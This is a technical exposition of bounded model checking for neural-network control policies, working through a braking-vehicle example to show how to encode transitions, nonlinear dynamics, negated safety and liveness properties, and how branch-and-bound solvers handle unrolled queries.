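The same action in the same state can have different consequences. Amir and colleagues point out that the transition relation T need not be deterministic even though the policy network is. Hosseini and colleagues define the transition relation as returning a set of possible next states, partly because of the wind in their spacecraft-landing task. The query represents each such influence as a *free variable*, which has bounds but no equation that determines its value.

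Suppose the braking vehicle might be on a slope that adds up to 0.2 to its speed in each step. The second transition equation becomes v′ = v + a + w, with 0 ≤ w ≤ 0.2 and a separate w for every step. On level ground, a run with starting speed v1 has a distance of at least 2 − 2v1 in its fifth state, so the vehicle is never past the wall by then and the query at k = 5 is unsatisfiable. With the slope, it has a solution in which w is 0.2 every time:

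| State | d | v | a | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| x2 | 7 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| x3 | 4.8 | 3.4 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| x4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | −4.6 | 0.2 |
| x5 | −1 | −2 | | |

The solver chooses the slope and the starting state together, so it finds a combination that breaks the requirement if one exists, however unlikely that combination is. Each step has its own slope variable because a single w for all steps would describe a constant slope, and an unsatisfiable answer would then not cover a road that gets steeper.

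Akintunde and colleagues handle the pilot's freedom differently. After some advisories, the pilot may choose any acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity. Their model allows only finitely many next states because their specification language can mix "on some path" with "on all paths". They therefore replace the interval with its two ends and its midpoint, which leaves every other acceleration outside the model. A plain safety check could have covered the whole interval with a free variable between the two bounds, since the equations are linear in the acceleration.

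### Dynamics that are not linear

All the constraints so far are linear or split into linear cases. Within each combination of cases, a solver only has to decide whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution, which it can do exactly. A sine or a product of two variables doesn't split into linear cases. iSAT3 accepts sines directly, but most network solvers do not. Marabou now accepts some constraints that are not piecewise linear, but Wu and colleagues report complete procedures only for the linear and piecewise-linear ones. The query format VNN-LIB 2.0 permits products of variables, so a given solver may not be able to handle every well-formed query.

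The usual remedy is the one already mentioned for tanh units, enclosing the nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear ones. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, demonstrate it on a pendulum. With angle θ, angular speed ω, torque u from the policy, mass m, length ℓ, gravity g and a time step Δ, the equations are

- θ′ = θ + Δω
- ω′ = ω + Δ((g/ℓ) sin θ + u/(mℓ²))

Everything is linear except sin θ. A new variable s takes its place, along with two bounds on s. For angles between 0 and 1, for example, one could use

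0.84θ ≤ s ≤ θ

At θ = 0.5 the sine is about 0.479, but the solver can assign s any value from 0.42 to 0.5. OVERT uses several line segments, placed to minimize the area between the bounds and the curve. It also moves the bounds slightly outwards to allow for rounding errors. Using more segments reduces the range of incorrect values s can take but creates more cases for the solver.

OVERT breaks a complicated expression into simple pieces, gives each piece a new variable, and then encloses each nonlinear piece separately. For a product of two variables, it shifts them to make them positive and uses x × y = exp(log x + log y), which contains only functions of a single variable.

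Such bounds hold only on the interval they were made for. At θ = −0.5, the bounds above would require s to be at least −0.42 and at most −0.5, which is impossible. Sidrane and colleagues therefore compute a range for the state at each step before they build the bounds for the next. The result still applies only to the pendulum in discrete time. They derived the two equations from the continuous laws of motion using Euler's method, a simple approximation, and the bounds on the sine do not account for the error from that approximation.

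A close approximation gives a weaker guarantee than an enclosure. Hosseini and colleagues replace the trigonometric functions in their environments with piecewise-linear approximations, which they note can be made as precise as desired. But if the approximate sine is slightly too low in some places and too high in others, the query may exclude the true next state. Sidrane and colleagues make the same objection to environment models fitted to data, since the original system may have a counterexample even if the fitted model has none.

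*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) handles nonlinear terms by adding linear bounds to the formula while keeping the exact terms, which leaves the formula's solutions unchanged. Pensieve has a nonlinear dependency because its inputs include both the throughput and the download time of each past chunk. Eliyahu and colleagues chose queries that fix one of the two, which makes the constraint linear but limits the answer to runs with the fixed values.

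### When T allows too much or too little

T often cannot be exact, and the kind of error determines which solver answers are reliable. If T allows every real step and some impossible ones, it is an *over-approximation*. The query then contains all real runs, so an unsatisfiable answer still rules out a violation in any of them. A satisfiable answer may be spurious, because the solver may have used an impossible step. If T allows only real steps but omits some, it is an *under-approximation*. Any violation the solver finds is then real, but an unsatisfiable answer does not rule out violations that use the omitted steps.

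| T allows | UNSAT at depth k | SAT at depth k |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the real steps | No violation within k states | Real violation |
| All real steps and some others | No violation within k states | Possibly spurious |
| Only some of the real steps | A violation may exist | Real violation |
| Some impossible steps, while omitting some real ones | A violation may exist | Possibly spurious |

When Eliyahu and colleagues cannot capture T exactly, they choose the second row so that they can trust an unsatisfiable answer. Marzari and colleagues likewise define multi-step verification for dynamics that are known or "conservatively approximated". The enclosed sine also belongs in the second row, and the pilot with three accelerations belongs in the third. A good approximation without an enclosure belongs in the last row, although its errors may be too small to matter in practice.

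A single model can combine approximations from different rows. A model that encloses the sine and limits the pilot to three accelerations would be in the last row, even though each choice is defensible by itself. It therefore helps to note whether each constraint allows too many behaviors or too few.

### A missing link

Deliberate approximations at least have a known direction. Mistakes in T have to be found first. Suppose someone models the braking vehicle's speed with the rule that it rises by at most 1 per step:

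v′ ≤ v + 1

The action a no longer appears in this constraint, so although the query still contains the copies of the network, the actions they compute have no effect. The constraint still looks reasonable because the policy never accelerates by more than 1.

At k = 4 the mistake does not show. The distance in the fourth state is at least 8 − 1 − 2 − 3 = 2, so the query is unsatisfiable. That answer is valid because the faulty rule still allows every real step, including those in which the vehicle brakes. At k = 5 the solver can return (8, 1), (7, 2), (5, 3), (2, 4), (−2, ...), which ends two units past the face of the wall, although the correct query is unsatisfiable.

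The error is visible in the third state. At distance 5 the network's action is −1, so the speed should fall from 3 to 2, but in the trace it rises to 4. Comparing each action with the next change in speed exposes the broken link, as does replaying the trace in a simulator. Someone who skipped these checks would blame the policy for a crash in which the model didn't apply the policy's braking action.

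A deterministic system also allows a test that doesn't depend on finding a violation. The test fixes the first state at (8, 1), leaves out the property, and requires v4 to differ from 2, the value computed by hand. The correct query then has no solution, while the faulty one has many.

### An index slip in print

Numbering is another source of error, because every variable exists in k versions. The paper on whiRL by Eliyahu and colleagues appears to contain such an error in its worked example, a toy query about a network with two inputs at k = 3. Both inputs stay between −1 and 1. If the output is positive, the environment raises each input by at most 1/2, and otherwise it lowers each by at most 1/2. The three copies of the network have the inputs (x1, x2), (x3, x4) and (x5, x6) and the outputs y1, y2 and y3. Here x1 to x6 are single numbers, not states.

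The printed constraint for a positive output is that, for i = 1 and i = 2, the input numbered i + 1 lies between input i and input i + 1/2 higher. For i = 1 this ties x1 to x2, the two inputs of the same copy. For i = 2 it ties x2 to x3, which are different quantities at different times. The intended links skip one number:

- y1 governs the change from x1 to x3 and from x2 to x4
- y2 governs the change from x3 to x5 and from x4 to x6

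Written out for the first pair, this is

- if y1 > 0, then x1 ≤ x3 ≤ x1 + 1/2
- if y1 ≤ 0, then x1 − 1/2 ≤ x3 ≤ x1

and the other three pairs follow the same pattern. One could read the printed indices as referring to whole states, which would make the links correct, but the same formula numbers the inputs from 1 to 6 when it gives their bounds. Those bounds seem to contain a misprint too, with i as the upper limit where the text has 1.

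Taken literally, the printed links are both too loose and too strict. They allow a run that starts at (1, 1) and continues with (1, −1), so the second input falls by 2 in one step. They also exclude every run that starts at (1, −1), because they require x1 and x2 to differ by at most 1/2. The query therefore belongs in the last row of the table, where neither answer is reliable.

Yet the toy query is unsatisfiable whether the links are correct, wrong or missing. The property is that the output stays below 10, and no input can violate it. If p and q are the outputs of the first hidden layer, the network in the paper computes ReLU(q − 2p + 1) − 2 ReLU(3p + q − 3). Neither p nor q can be negative, and the largest possible value is 4, at p = 0 and q = 3. The slip is in a printed illustration, not in the tool's code, but it shows how an indexing error can leave the expected answer unchanged.

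Recorded runs are a good way to catch such errors. In the braking example, someone might write v2 = v1 + a2 instead of v1 + a1, and do the same at every later step, so that each action takes effect one step early. The modeled vehicle then brakes too soon. From (8, 1) it still reaches (7, 2), but the next state is (5, 1) instead of (5, 3). If the user enters the states of the real run as fixed values and leaves out the property, the query should be satisfiable. Here it is unsatisfiable, which proves that T excludes real behavior. Recorded runs cannot reveal a T that allows too much, since a looser T also accepts them.

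### Constraints that no run can meet

In the extreme case, the constraints contradict each other and exclude every run. The query is then unsatisfiable for any property, and the solver's answer looks the same as a successful proof. Marabou can produce a proof certificate for an unsatisfiable query, but the certificate would not expose the mistake, because it correctly confirms only that the query is unsatisfiable.

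A plausible bound can exclude every run from the query. Suppose the user of the braking example adds v ≥ 0 for every state because the vehicle is driving towards the wall. The policy keeps braking after the vehicle has stopped, which sends it into reverse, and every run has a negative speed by the seventh state. At k = 7 the query therefore contains no runs, and the solver would return UNSAT even for the requirement that the distance never drops below 100.

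The test is to remove the property and solve what is left. As *Synthesizing Update Schedules with Game-Based Extension of Bounded Model Checking* (2026) sets out, the initial condition and the chained transitions already describe the runs of a system, and the property comes on top. For k = 3 the remaining formula is

I(x1) ∧ T(x1, x2) ∧ T(x2, x3)

If this query is satisfiable, at least one run exists. If it is not, the answer to the original query is uninformative, and the user can remove constraints one at a time until the query becomes satisfiable.

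The test must be repeated at each depth. With v ≥ 0, it still succeeds at k = 6, because a vehicle that starts from (10, 0) has the speeds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2 and reverses only later. Pensieve's counter can cause the same problem. If five chunks remain at the start and the counter may not fall below 0, no run has more than six states, so no run can satisfy a query with k = 7.

Finding one run does not show that all the real runs are present. At k = 6, the bound v ≥ 0 has already removed the run from (8, 1), whose speed is −2 in the fifth state, but the test does not detect this. Entering that run as fixed values reveals that it is missing.

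## Adding the negated property

The constraints so far describe all runs of the braking vehicle. The last part of the query restricts these to runs in which something goes wrong.

As in a one-step query, the user adds the negation of the requirement. If the user added the requirement itself, the solver could return the run from (8, 1), which would show only that the vehicle stays safe from one of infinitely many starting states.

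The negation must cover the whole sentence. The opposite of "in every run, every state has d > −1" is "in some run, some state has d ≤ −1". Flipping the inequality but keeping the second "every" would mean searching for a run with d ≤ −1 in all states. No such run exists because every run starts at distance 8 or more, so the answer would be UNSAT for any policy. Rules of the form "in this situation, do that" are also easy to negate incorrectly. Their opposite is that the situation occurs and the agent takes a different action.

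All the formulas below begin with the initial condition and the chained transitions, I(x1) ∧ T(x1, x2) ∧ ... ∧ T(xk−1, xk), shortened here to Run.

### A bad state at some step, or at one particular step

A requirement that must hold throughout gives the general query already introduced:

Run ∧ (B(x1) ∨ B(x2) ∨ ... ∨ B(xk))

In the braking example, the bracket is d1 ≤ −1 ∨ ... ∨ d6 ≤ −1. The first five cases are impossible because the distance is at least 0 in those states, so whether the query at k = 6 has a solution depends only on d6.

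Some requirements concern a single moment, such as a deadline. The query is then

Run ∧ B(xk)

This form misses a run that is bad earlier but has recovered by step k. Akintunde and colleagues used it for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots, and counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically. The pilot's aircraft started about 130 feet above the other one. If it was initially sinking at 28.5 feet per second, unsafe states were possible at seconds two through five but not at the sixth, because the aircraft had climbed away by then, so checking only the sixth second would have missed them. At 22.5 feet per second they were possible only at the third second, and at 19.5 there were none.

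Their condition ignores horizontal distance. In the violation at 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft still had 22 seconds before losing horizontal separation, so the trace shows a risky approach rather than a near-collision.

The bad condition can also change from one time step to the next. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a separate set of unsafe states for each time step in its definition of a system controlled by a neural network. For the braking vehicle, one could forbid d ≤ 4 in the first three states and d ≤ −1 afterwards.

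### One query or k queries

A user can check "at some step" with one query that contains the whole "or", or with k queries that each check one step.

Separate queries are simpler than a combined one. The query for step 3 needs only three states, and the solver doesn't have to choose where the violation occurs. The queries can run on several computers, and if the one for step 6 runs out of time, the answers for steps 1 to 5 remain valid. Solving them in order also finds the earliest violation. However, separate queries repeat work. Six queries with one to six copies of the network contain 21 copies in total, while the combined query contains six, and the solver's results about the early copies are lost between queries unless the tool saves them. In a mixed-integer program, the combined query also needs extra binary variables for the "or", but these add little compared with the network.

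Akintunde and colleagues compared putting all sequences of the pilot's choices into one query with writing a separate query for each sequence. Their pilot picks one of three accelerations each second, which gives 3^4 = 81 possible sequences in four seconds. For one second of flight, the combined query was faster (0.04 seconds against 0.7). For four seconds from the safe starting speed, the combined query had no answer after two hours, while the 81 separate queries took 110 seconds run one after another and 40 seconds on eight parallel processes. At 28.5 feet per second and five seconds of flight, where there was a violation to find, the combined query took 751 seconds. The separate queries took about 2 seconds because the first one tried had a solution. These queries were split by the pilot's choices, not by step, so the results only suggest that splitting by step would also help.

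If the user raises the bound k by one at a time, each new query has to check only its last state for a violation, because earlier queries have already ruled out violations in the others.

### A bad action in a given situation

When the requirement concerns what the agent does, B refers to the state and the action together:

Run ∧ (B(x1, a1) ∨ ... ∨ B(xk, ak))

For example, the braking vehicle should not gain half a unit of speed or more when its speed is already 3 or more, so the bad pairs are those with v ≥ 3 and a ≥ 1/2. At k = 3 this query has a solution that goes from (10, 1) through (9, 2) to (7, 3), where the action is 1. A one-step check might instead return a speed that no run reaches.

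Eliyahu and colleagues wrote all four requirements for the job scheduler DeepRM in this form. The machines have 10 units of processor and 10 of memory, and a small job needs one of each for a single time step. One bad pair is half-used machines with five small jobs in the queue, and the action "wait". Another is full machines with five small jobs in the queue, and any action except "wait". The condition for the second pair contains an "or" of its own, because any of the other actions could have the highest score.

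### Bad behaviour that lasts

One poor decision is often harmless. If a video player picks a low resolution for one chunk on a fast connection, hardly anyone will mind, but a whole film in low resolution is a failure. Here the user defines *good* states with a predicate G and looks for a run that contains none of them from step l to step k:

Run ∧ ¬G(xl) ∧ ¬G(xl+1) ∧ ... ∧ ¬G(xk)

Eliyahu and colleagues call this *bounded liveness*. In model checking, a *safety* property states that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property states that something good eventually happens. The property here does not restrict the agent's behavior before step l.

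Suppose the braking vehicle must eventually start backing away from the wall. A good state has v < 0, so the query requires v ≥ 0 in every state from l to k. With l = 1 and k = 6, the run from (10, 0) is a solution. At k = 7 the query has no solution, because every vehicle has reversed by then.

With l fixed, a larger depth k makes a violation harder to achieve, because the bad behaviour must last longer. So k is part of the requirement, and the user has to decide how long the behaviour must last to count as a violation. In the query for a bad state at some step, by contrast, a larger k gives the solver more places to find a violation.

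### Something good must eventually happen

Without a time limit, only an infinite run can break a requirement of this kind, and a query has only k states. The solution, which Biere and colleagues already used for their shift register, is to look for a *lasso*, a finite run that returns to an earlier state:

Run ∧ ¬G(x1) ∧ ... ∧ ¬G(xk) ∧ (xk = x1 ∨ xk = x2 ∨ ... ∨ xk = xk−1)

Once a state recurs, the part in between can repeat forever, and since no state in it is good, nothing good ever happens.

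The braking system has exactly one state that leads back to itself. At distance 6 and speed 0, the action is 0, so the vehicle stays where it is. If runs could start there, the lasso (6, 0), (6, 0) would be a counterexample at k = 2 to the requirement that the vehicle eventually backs away. But runs start at distance 8 or more, so this lasso is not a valid counterexample.

For the congestion controller Aurora, each state contains a history of ten entries, and a lasso must also be consistent with this history. If the run alternates between two states, the entries must alternate too, as x, y, x, y, ... in one state and y, x, y, x, ... in the next. This requires k = 3 in the formula, because the third state repeats the first.

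A lasso requires the whole state to recur, which Pensieve's count of remaining chunks prevents. The lasso query is therefore unsatisfiable for any policy, even one that always picks the worst resolution. Leaving the counter out of the state comparison would be unsound, because the network takes it as input and may act differently when it is lower. Eliyahu and colleagues instead used bounded liveness for Pensieve, which also suits videos because they have a finite length.

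Lasso queries also miss infinite runs that never repeat a state. A digital circuit has finitely many states, so every infinite run eventually repeats one, but a system with real-valued states can run forever without repeating. For example, a vehicle that halves its distance to the wall at each step, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1 and so on, never reaches the wall and never repeats a state. This run violates the requirement that the vehicle eventually touch the wall, but no lasso query will find it at any depth. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such violations.

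Yang and colleagues use nearly the opposite formula in their tool Reinfier. Their version of "eventually" counts a run of k states as a violation if no state repeats and none is good, which is closer to bounded liveness. It would not report the vehicle that stands still at distance 6 forever, but it would report a run that becomes good one step after the query ends. So when whiRL and Reinfier give different results for a liveness property, as they do for one of Aurora's, they may have checked different properties.

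### One requirement, three queries

Take the requirement "do not keep the sending rate low when the network is good". Eliyahu and colleagues define a good network for Aurora by ranges on its ten-entry history. All latency gradients must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, all latency ratios between 1.00 and 1.01, and all sending ratios must equal 1, which means that every packet arrives. Aurora raises the rate if its output is positive. The requirement can then become any of these queries:

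| Query | Condition on the run | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action at some step | Good network and output ≤ 0 in at least one state | A single decision not to raise the rate |
| Bounded liveness, l = 1 and k = 5 | Good network and output ≤ 0 in all five states | Five such decisions in a row, even if the sixth raises the rate |
| Lasso | Good network and output ≤ 0 in every state, and the last state equals an earlier one | A run that can go on forever without raising the rate |

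A policy that raises the rate at every second step fails only the query in the top row. A lasso counts as a failure under all three queries, because repeating its loop gives a run of any length without a raise. The word "keep" in the requirement suggests one of the lower two rows, and Eliyahu and colleagues chose the lasso.

In the lower two rows, the network must stay good throughout the run. The requirement does not apply to a state with a congested network, so such a state counts as good in the sense of G whatever the agent does. A single congested state therefore excludes a run from consideration.

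Aurora's state does not contain the sending rate, so all three queries check for a sender that does not raise its rate instead of one that keeps its rate low. A sender that already uses all the available capacity could be right to hold its rate, but doing so would still count as a violation.

Eliyahu and colleagues also checked a weaker requirement, that Aurora should not get stuck at its current rate. The bad output is defined as exactly 0, so a policy that changed the rate by a millionth at each step would pass, even though the change would be negligible. A small range around 0 would have matched the intention better.

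### Strict inequalities

The vehicle may touch the wall but not go past it, so the natural requirement is d ≥ 0 and its negation is d < 0. Mixed-integer solvers do not accept strict inequalities, and replacing this one with d ≤ 0 changes the answer. At k = 5, no run has a distance below 0, but the run from (8, 1) reaches exactly 0 in its fifth state. The solver would report that run as a violation, although the vehicle has only touched the wall.

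The usual remedy is a small margin, such as d ≤ −0.001. The query then does not detect a vehicle that is past the wall by less than 0.001. The margin must also exceed the solver's tolerance, since these solvers work with rounded numbers and accept solutions that violate a constraint by a small amount, often about a millionth.

The braking example avoids the problem by requiring the distance d to stay strictly above −1. The exact negation is d ≤ −1, which any solver accepts. Akintunde and colleagues allow only strict inequalities in their specification language. Their requirement for the two aircraft is h > 100 or h < −100, and its negation is −100 ≤ h ≤ 100. A user who needs a non-strict requirement such as e ≥ c has to write e > c − ε with a small ε, which makes the check slightly inexact.

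Most of Aurora's requirements have negations that are non-strict inequalities. The negation of "raise the rate" is an output ≤ 0, and the negation of "lower the rate" is an output ≥ 0, so holding the rate violates both requirements. "Do not lower the rate" is more awkward because its negation is a strict inequality, an output < 0.

### Thresholds chosen by hand

The limit of 1.01 for a good latency ratio does not come from Aurora's design. Eliyahu and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest trying several values. An unsatisfiable answer for ratios up to 1.01 does not cover a ratio of 1.02, and a violation found with a limit of 1.01 might disappear with a limit of 1.005.

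Zangooei and colleagues criticise whiRL and similar tools for checking only hand-picked points, which cover little of the input space and require an expert to choose. This is a little harsh on whiRL, since one of its requirements for Aurora covers all sending ratios of 2 or more, although most of its ranges are very narrow. The properties Zangooei and colleagues propose compare two decisions of the same policy, for instance by requiring that the sending rate not go up when packet loss does, so nobody has to define good network conditions. The user still chooses how much the loss may rise and how much change in the action to tolerate, so the approach replaces some arbitrary constants with others.

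Another option is to search for the value at which the answer changes. Widening a range in the bad condition can only add violations, so the answer changes at only one value, which a binary search can find. Amir and colleagues did this to find how sharply Aurora might cut its rate on an excellent network. Yang and colleagues searched for the packet loss at which Aurora always slows down. The search gave a sending ratio of about 50, compared with the hand-picked threshold of 2.

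A mixed-integer solver can sometimes find the threshold at which a query's answer changes directly, because it can minimise a quantity as well as check constraints. Hosseini and colleagues use this minimisation to check inequalities about a single step. For the braking vehicle, the smallest possible value of the fifth distance, d5, is 0, which answers the query for every threshold on d5.

A property can also omit one end of a range. For a policy that balances a pole on a cart, Hosseini and colleagues print the requirement that the angle θ is at most ε and the cart stays within one unit of the centre. Since θ can be negative, a pole that falls to the other side meets the angle condition, and a solver would not report it as a violation. The missing lower bound may be a misprint, as their requirement for the lunar lander correctly limits the absolute value of the angle.

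### Where runs may start

A narrow initial set can make every violation unreachable. If the braking vehicle could start only at speed 0, the distance would be exactly 0 in the sixth state of every run, whatever the starting distance. The query at k = 6 would be unsatisfiable, but this result would not apply to vehicles that are moving at the start.

The initial set can also conflict with the bad condition. Pensieve's runs start after one video chunk, with all earlier download times in the history set to zero. One of its requirements concerns slow connections, where past chunks took longer than four seconds to download. If that condition covered the whole history, including the zeros, no initial state could meet it, and a query that starts counting at l = 1 would be unsatisfiable for any policy. The condition therefore has to exclude the zero entries that stand in for missing chunks.

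Eliyahu and colleagues let Aurora start in any state, because a congestion controller has to cope with sudden changes such as a new route. Unrolling is therefore unnecessary for finding a single bad action. If a run contains such an action in its fourth state, another run can start in that state, so k = 1 already finds the violation. Only requirements about lasting behaviour need more copies of the policy network. Allowing every initial state also means that a violation may start from a history that no real computer network would produce.

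When a requirement concerns an action in a given situation, the user can test whether the situation can occur by dropping the action from the bad condition. In the braking example, this leaves v ≥ 3. At k = 2 the speed is at most 2, so this query has no solution, and the full query is unsatisfiable however the policy acts at high speed. At k = 3 a speed of 3 is possible, and the answer starts to depend on the policy.

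## Solving the query and choosing how many steps to check

The query is now complete except for the depth k. Nobody knows in advance how many steps it takes for something to go wrong, so the usual procedure starts with short runs:

1. Set k = 1.
2. Build the query for depth k and solve it.
3. If it is satisfiable, stop, because the solver has found a violation.
4. If it is unsatisfiable, raise k by 1 and return to step 2, unless time has run out.

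Eliyahu and colleagues recommend this procedure, a form of *iterative deepening*, because a larger k can reveal more violations but also makes the query take more computation. Starting with a small k finds short violations quickly.

Very small depths may not test the policy at all. In the braking example, the first action affects the distance only in the third state, so the answers at k = 1 and k = 2 would be the same for any policy.

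Step 3 suits requirements of the form "nothing bad ever happens". For bounded liveness, the loop should instead stop at the first UNSAT, because a larger k makes violations harder and every later answer will also be UNSAT. The last satisfiable depth shows how long the bad behaviour can continue.

### How a solver works through a query

Most solvers for ReLU networks use *branch and bound*, which alternates between computing ranges and splitting into cases. The solver starts from the input ranges and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the range of a ReLU's input z lies on one side of zero, the ReLU's phase is fixed and the unit becomes a linear equation.

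A unit is undecided if its input z could be positive or negative. The solver first tries to solve the query without choosing a phase for the unit, using linear constraints on its output r that hold in both phases: r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, and an upper limit that depends on the range of z. If z lies between −2 and 2, for example, the upper limit is r ≤ (z + 2)/2. A mixed-integer solver gets the same limit by letting the binary variable δ take any value between 0 and 1.

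This simplified query, the *relaxation*, contains only linear constraints, which a solver can check quickly. If it has no solution, neither does the exact query. If it has a solution in which every r equals max(0, z), that solution also satisfies the exact query. Otherwise the solver picks an undecided unit and creates two subproblems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Each choice narrows the ranges of other units and often fixes some of their phases. The answer is SAT as soon as one subproblem has a solution, and UNSAT once the solver has ruled out all of them.

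The order of the splits matters a great deal. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate this with a network that has two ReLUs and computes

y = ReLU(p − q) − ReLU(2p)

for p between −1 and 1 and q between 0 and 1. The query asks whether y can be −0.5 or less. Suppose the solver splits on the unit with input 2p. In the inactive case p is at most 0, so p − q is at most 0 as well, y is 0, and the solver can discard the case immediately. If it splits on the other unit first, both cases leave the phase of the 2p unit open, and the solver may have to examine all four combinations.

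### Solving the braking example

The braking policy has one ReLU per copy, and the ranges determine whether it is active or inactive in most copies. The unit is inactive in the first two copies and undecided in the third, as the bounds on z showed. In the fourth state the distance is between 2 and 7, so the unit is active. The last two copies don't affect any distance in the query, so the user can omit them. Only the unit in the third copy is still undecided, so checking two linear cases is enough.

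With R for the output of that unit, every later distance follows from the starting state:

- R = ReLU(8 − d1 + 2·v1)
- d2 = d1 − v1
- d3 = d1 − 2·v1 − 1
- d4 = d1 − 3·v1 − 3
- d5 = d1 − 4·v1 − 6 + R
- d6 = 2R − 2·v1

The table compares the smallest distance any run reaches in each state with the lower limit from *interval bounds*. These are ranges the solver passes from step to step, treating distance and speed as if they were independent.

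| k | Lower limit on dk from interval bounds | Smallest dk that a run reaches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | UNSAT |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | UNSAT |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | UNSAT |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | UNSAT |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | UNSAT |
| 6 | −7 | −2 | SAT |

Up to k = 4, the interval bounds are exact and prove the requirement without any case split. At k = 5, they no longer prove it. The fourth distance lies between 2 and 7 and the fourth speed between 1 and 4, so the bounds allow d5 to be as low as 2 − 4 = −2, which would be a bad state. But no run combines that distance with that speed. The vehicle that is 2 units from the wall started at (8, 1) and braked in its third state, so its speed is 2. The vehicle with speed 4 started at (10, 1), has not yet braked, and is still 4 units away. Both are at distance 0 one step later.

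The full query keeps distance and speed linked through the starting state. If the third unit is inactive, d1 ≥ 8 + 2·v1 and R = 0, which gives d5 ≥ 2 − 2·v1. If it is active, R = 8 − d1 + 2·v1 and d5 is exactly 2 − 2·v1. Since v1 is at most 1, d5 is at least 0 in both cases, and the answer is UNSAT. The relaxation would also have been enough, because substituting R ≥ 8 − d1 + 2·v1 into the formula for d5 gives the same lower bound without splitting into cases.

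At k = 6 the inactive case has d6 = −2·v1, which is −1 or less for any starting speed of at least 1/2. The condition d1 ≥ 8 + 2·v1 still has to hold, and it can, since the starting distance may be as large as 10. The active case has solutions too. Together, the two cases show that a run reaches a bad state in x6 exactly when

v1 ≥ 1/2 and d1 ≥ 8.5 + v1

This covers a little under a fifth of the starting rectangle. The worst start is (10, 1), which leads to d6 = −2. So of two vehicles that start at full speed, the one farther away can be the one that crashes, because it has more time to speed up before the policy brakes. A user who stopped at k = 5 would have received five correct UNSAT answers without finding the crash.

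If the user keeps all six copies, the interval bounds also leave the sixth unit undecided, with an input between −2 and 14. Its true range is 5 to 9, so it is always active. Splitting on it would be harmless but useless, because its action affects no distance in the query. A common rule for selecting splits, called *polarity*, would avoid this by choosing the unit whose range is most evenly balanced around zero. Here that is the third unit, with a range of −2 to 2.

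### How the cost grows

With n ReLUs per copy, k copies have up to 2^(kn) phase combinations, so each further step multiplies the worst case by 2^n. For the braking query with six copies, the formula gives 64 combinations, but the solver had to consider only two. The formula predicts run time poorly because run time depends on how many units remain undecided. That number usually grows faster than k, because ranges tend to widen from step to step and leave more units undecided in later copies.

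Hosseini and colleagues measured the growth on their spacecraft-landing policy. The requirement was that the lander's angle stay within a given tolerance after exactly t transitions, with random wind along the way. They compared the older construction, which rebuilds the network for each step, with the mixed-integer encoding that passes the hidden state along. They ran this encoding both on its own and with two techniques that they added to it. With a tolerance of 6 degrees and a time limit of 10,000 seconds, the run times in seconds were:

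| Transitions | Rebuilt network | Hidden state passed along | With both added techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 7 | timeout | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 9 | timeout | 776.0 | 234.8 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

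One of the added techniques, *bound propagation through time*, computes a range for every part of the state, including the hidden state, and uses these ranges as the starting point for the next step. If the final range meets the requirement, the check is finished without solving a mixed-integer program. This explains the nearly instant answers in the first three rows.

The ranges soon become too wide to settle the query. Hosseini and colleagues show why with a small recurrent network whose output is always 0. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so they can prove that the output is at most 2 for two steps but not for three. In the experiment, bounds alone settled every query with one or two transitions, one of the three queries with three transitions, and none with more.

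The other technique, *adaptive splitting*, uses the same ranges to fix as many ReLU phases as possible before the mixed-integer solver starts. This mostly reduces the number of splits, because ranges that are too wide to prove the requirement can still show that a particular unit is always active.

In Hosseini and colleagues' figures, their method is 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the plain mixed-integer version at ten transitions, depending on the tolerance. This is less than the speed-up of around an order of magnitude that they describe at larger depths.

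The plain mixed-integer version took 240 times as long to check ten transitions as to check one, an increase of about 1.8 times per step. This is far below the worst case for the policy's 64 recurrent units, in which each step would multiply the work by 2^64. But the growth is still exponential, so doubling the time limit or the computer's speed adds only roughly one more step.

The table also shows that iterative deepening with the fastest method takes about 1,080 seconds for all ten queries, compared with 396 seconds for the last one alone. The earlier queries are still useful because each checks the angle at a different step.

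### Computing the reachable states once per step

Solving a new query at each depth repeats the work for the early steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, avoid this by computing the exact set of reachable states after each step and continuing from there. They divide the state space into polygons on which the policy network is linear. If the environment is linear too, one step of the system maps each polygon to another polygon, so the program only has to calculate where the corners go. If the new set overlaps the bad states, there is a violation; otherwise, the program moves on to the next step.

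In the braking example, the starting states form a rectangle, which two steps turn into a parallelogram with corners (7, 2), (9, 2), (7, 3) and (5, 3). The ReLU changes phase at d = 7, and this line happens to cut the parallelogram along its diagonal into two triangles. All later distances up to x5 are at most 7, so no more cuts are needed. In x6 the corners of the triangles have distances 0, 0, −2 and 2. The smallest is −2, as in the solution above.

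Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with Reluplex on three controllers from earlier research, with a limit of one hour:

| Controller | Steps with reachable sets | Steps with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (violation found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum started close to upright, with its angle and angular speed both between −0.35 and 0.35, and both had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The first violation came at step 51, after about half an hour of computing. Reluplex could not realistically have reached that depth. Sotoudeh and Thakur had replaced the controller's original tanh units with piecewise-linear ones, so the violation applies to the modified controller.

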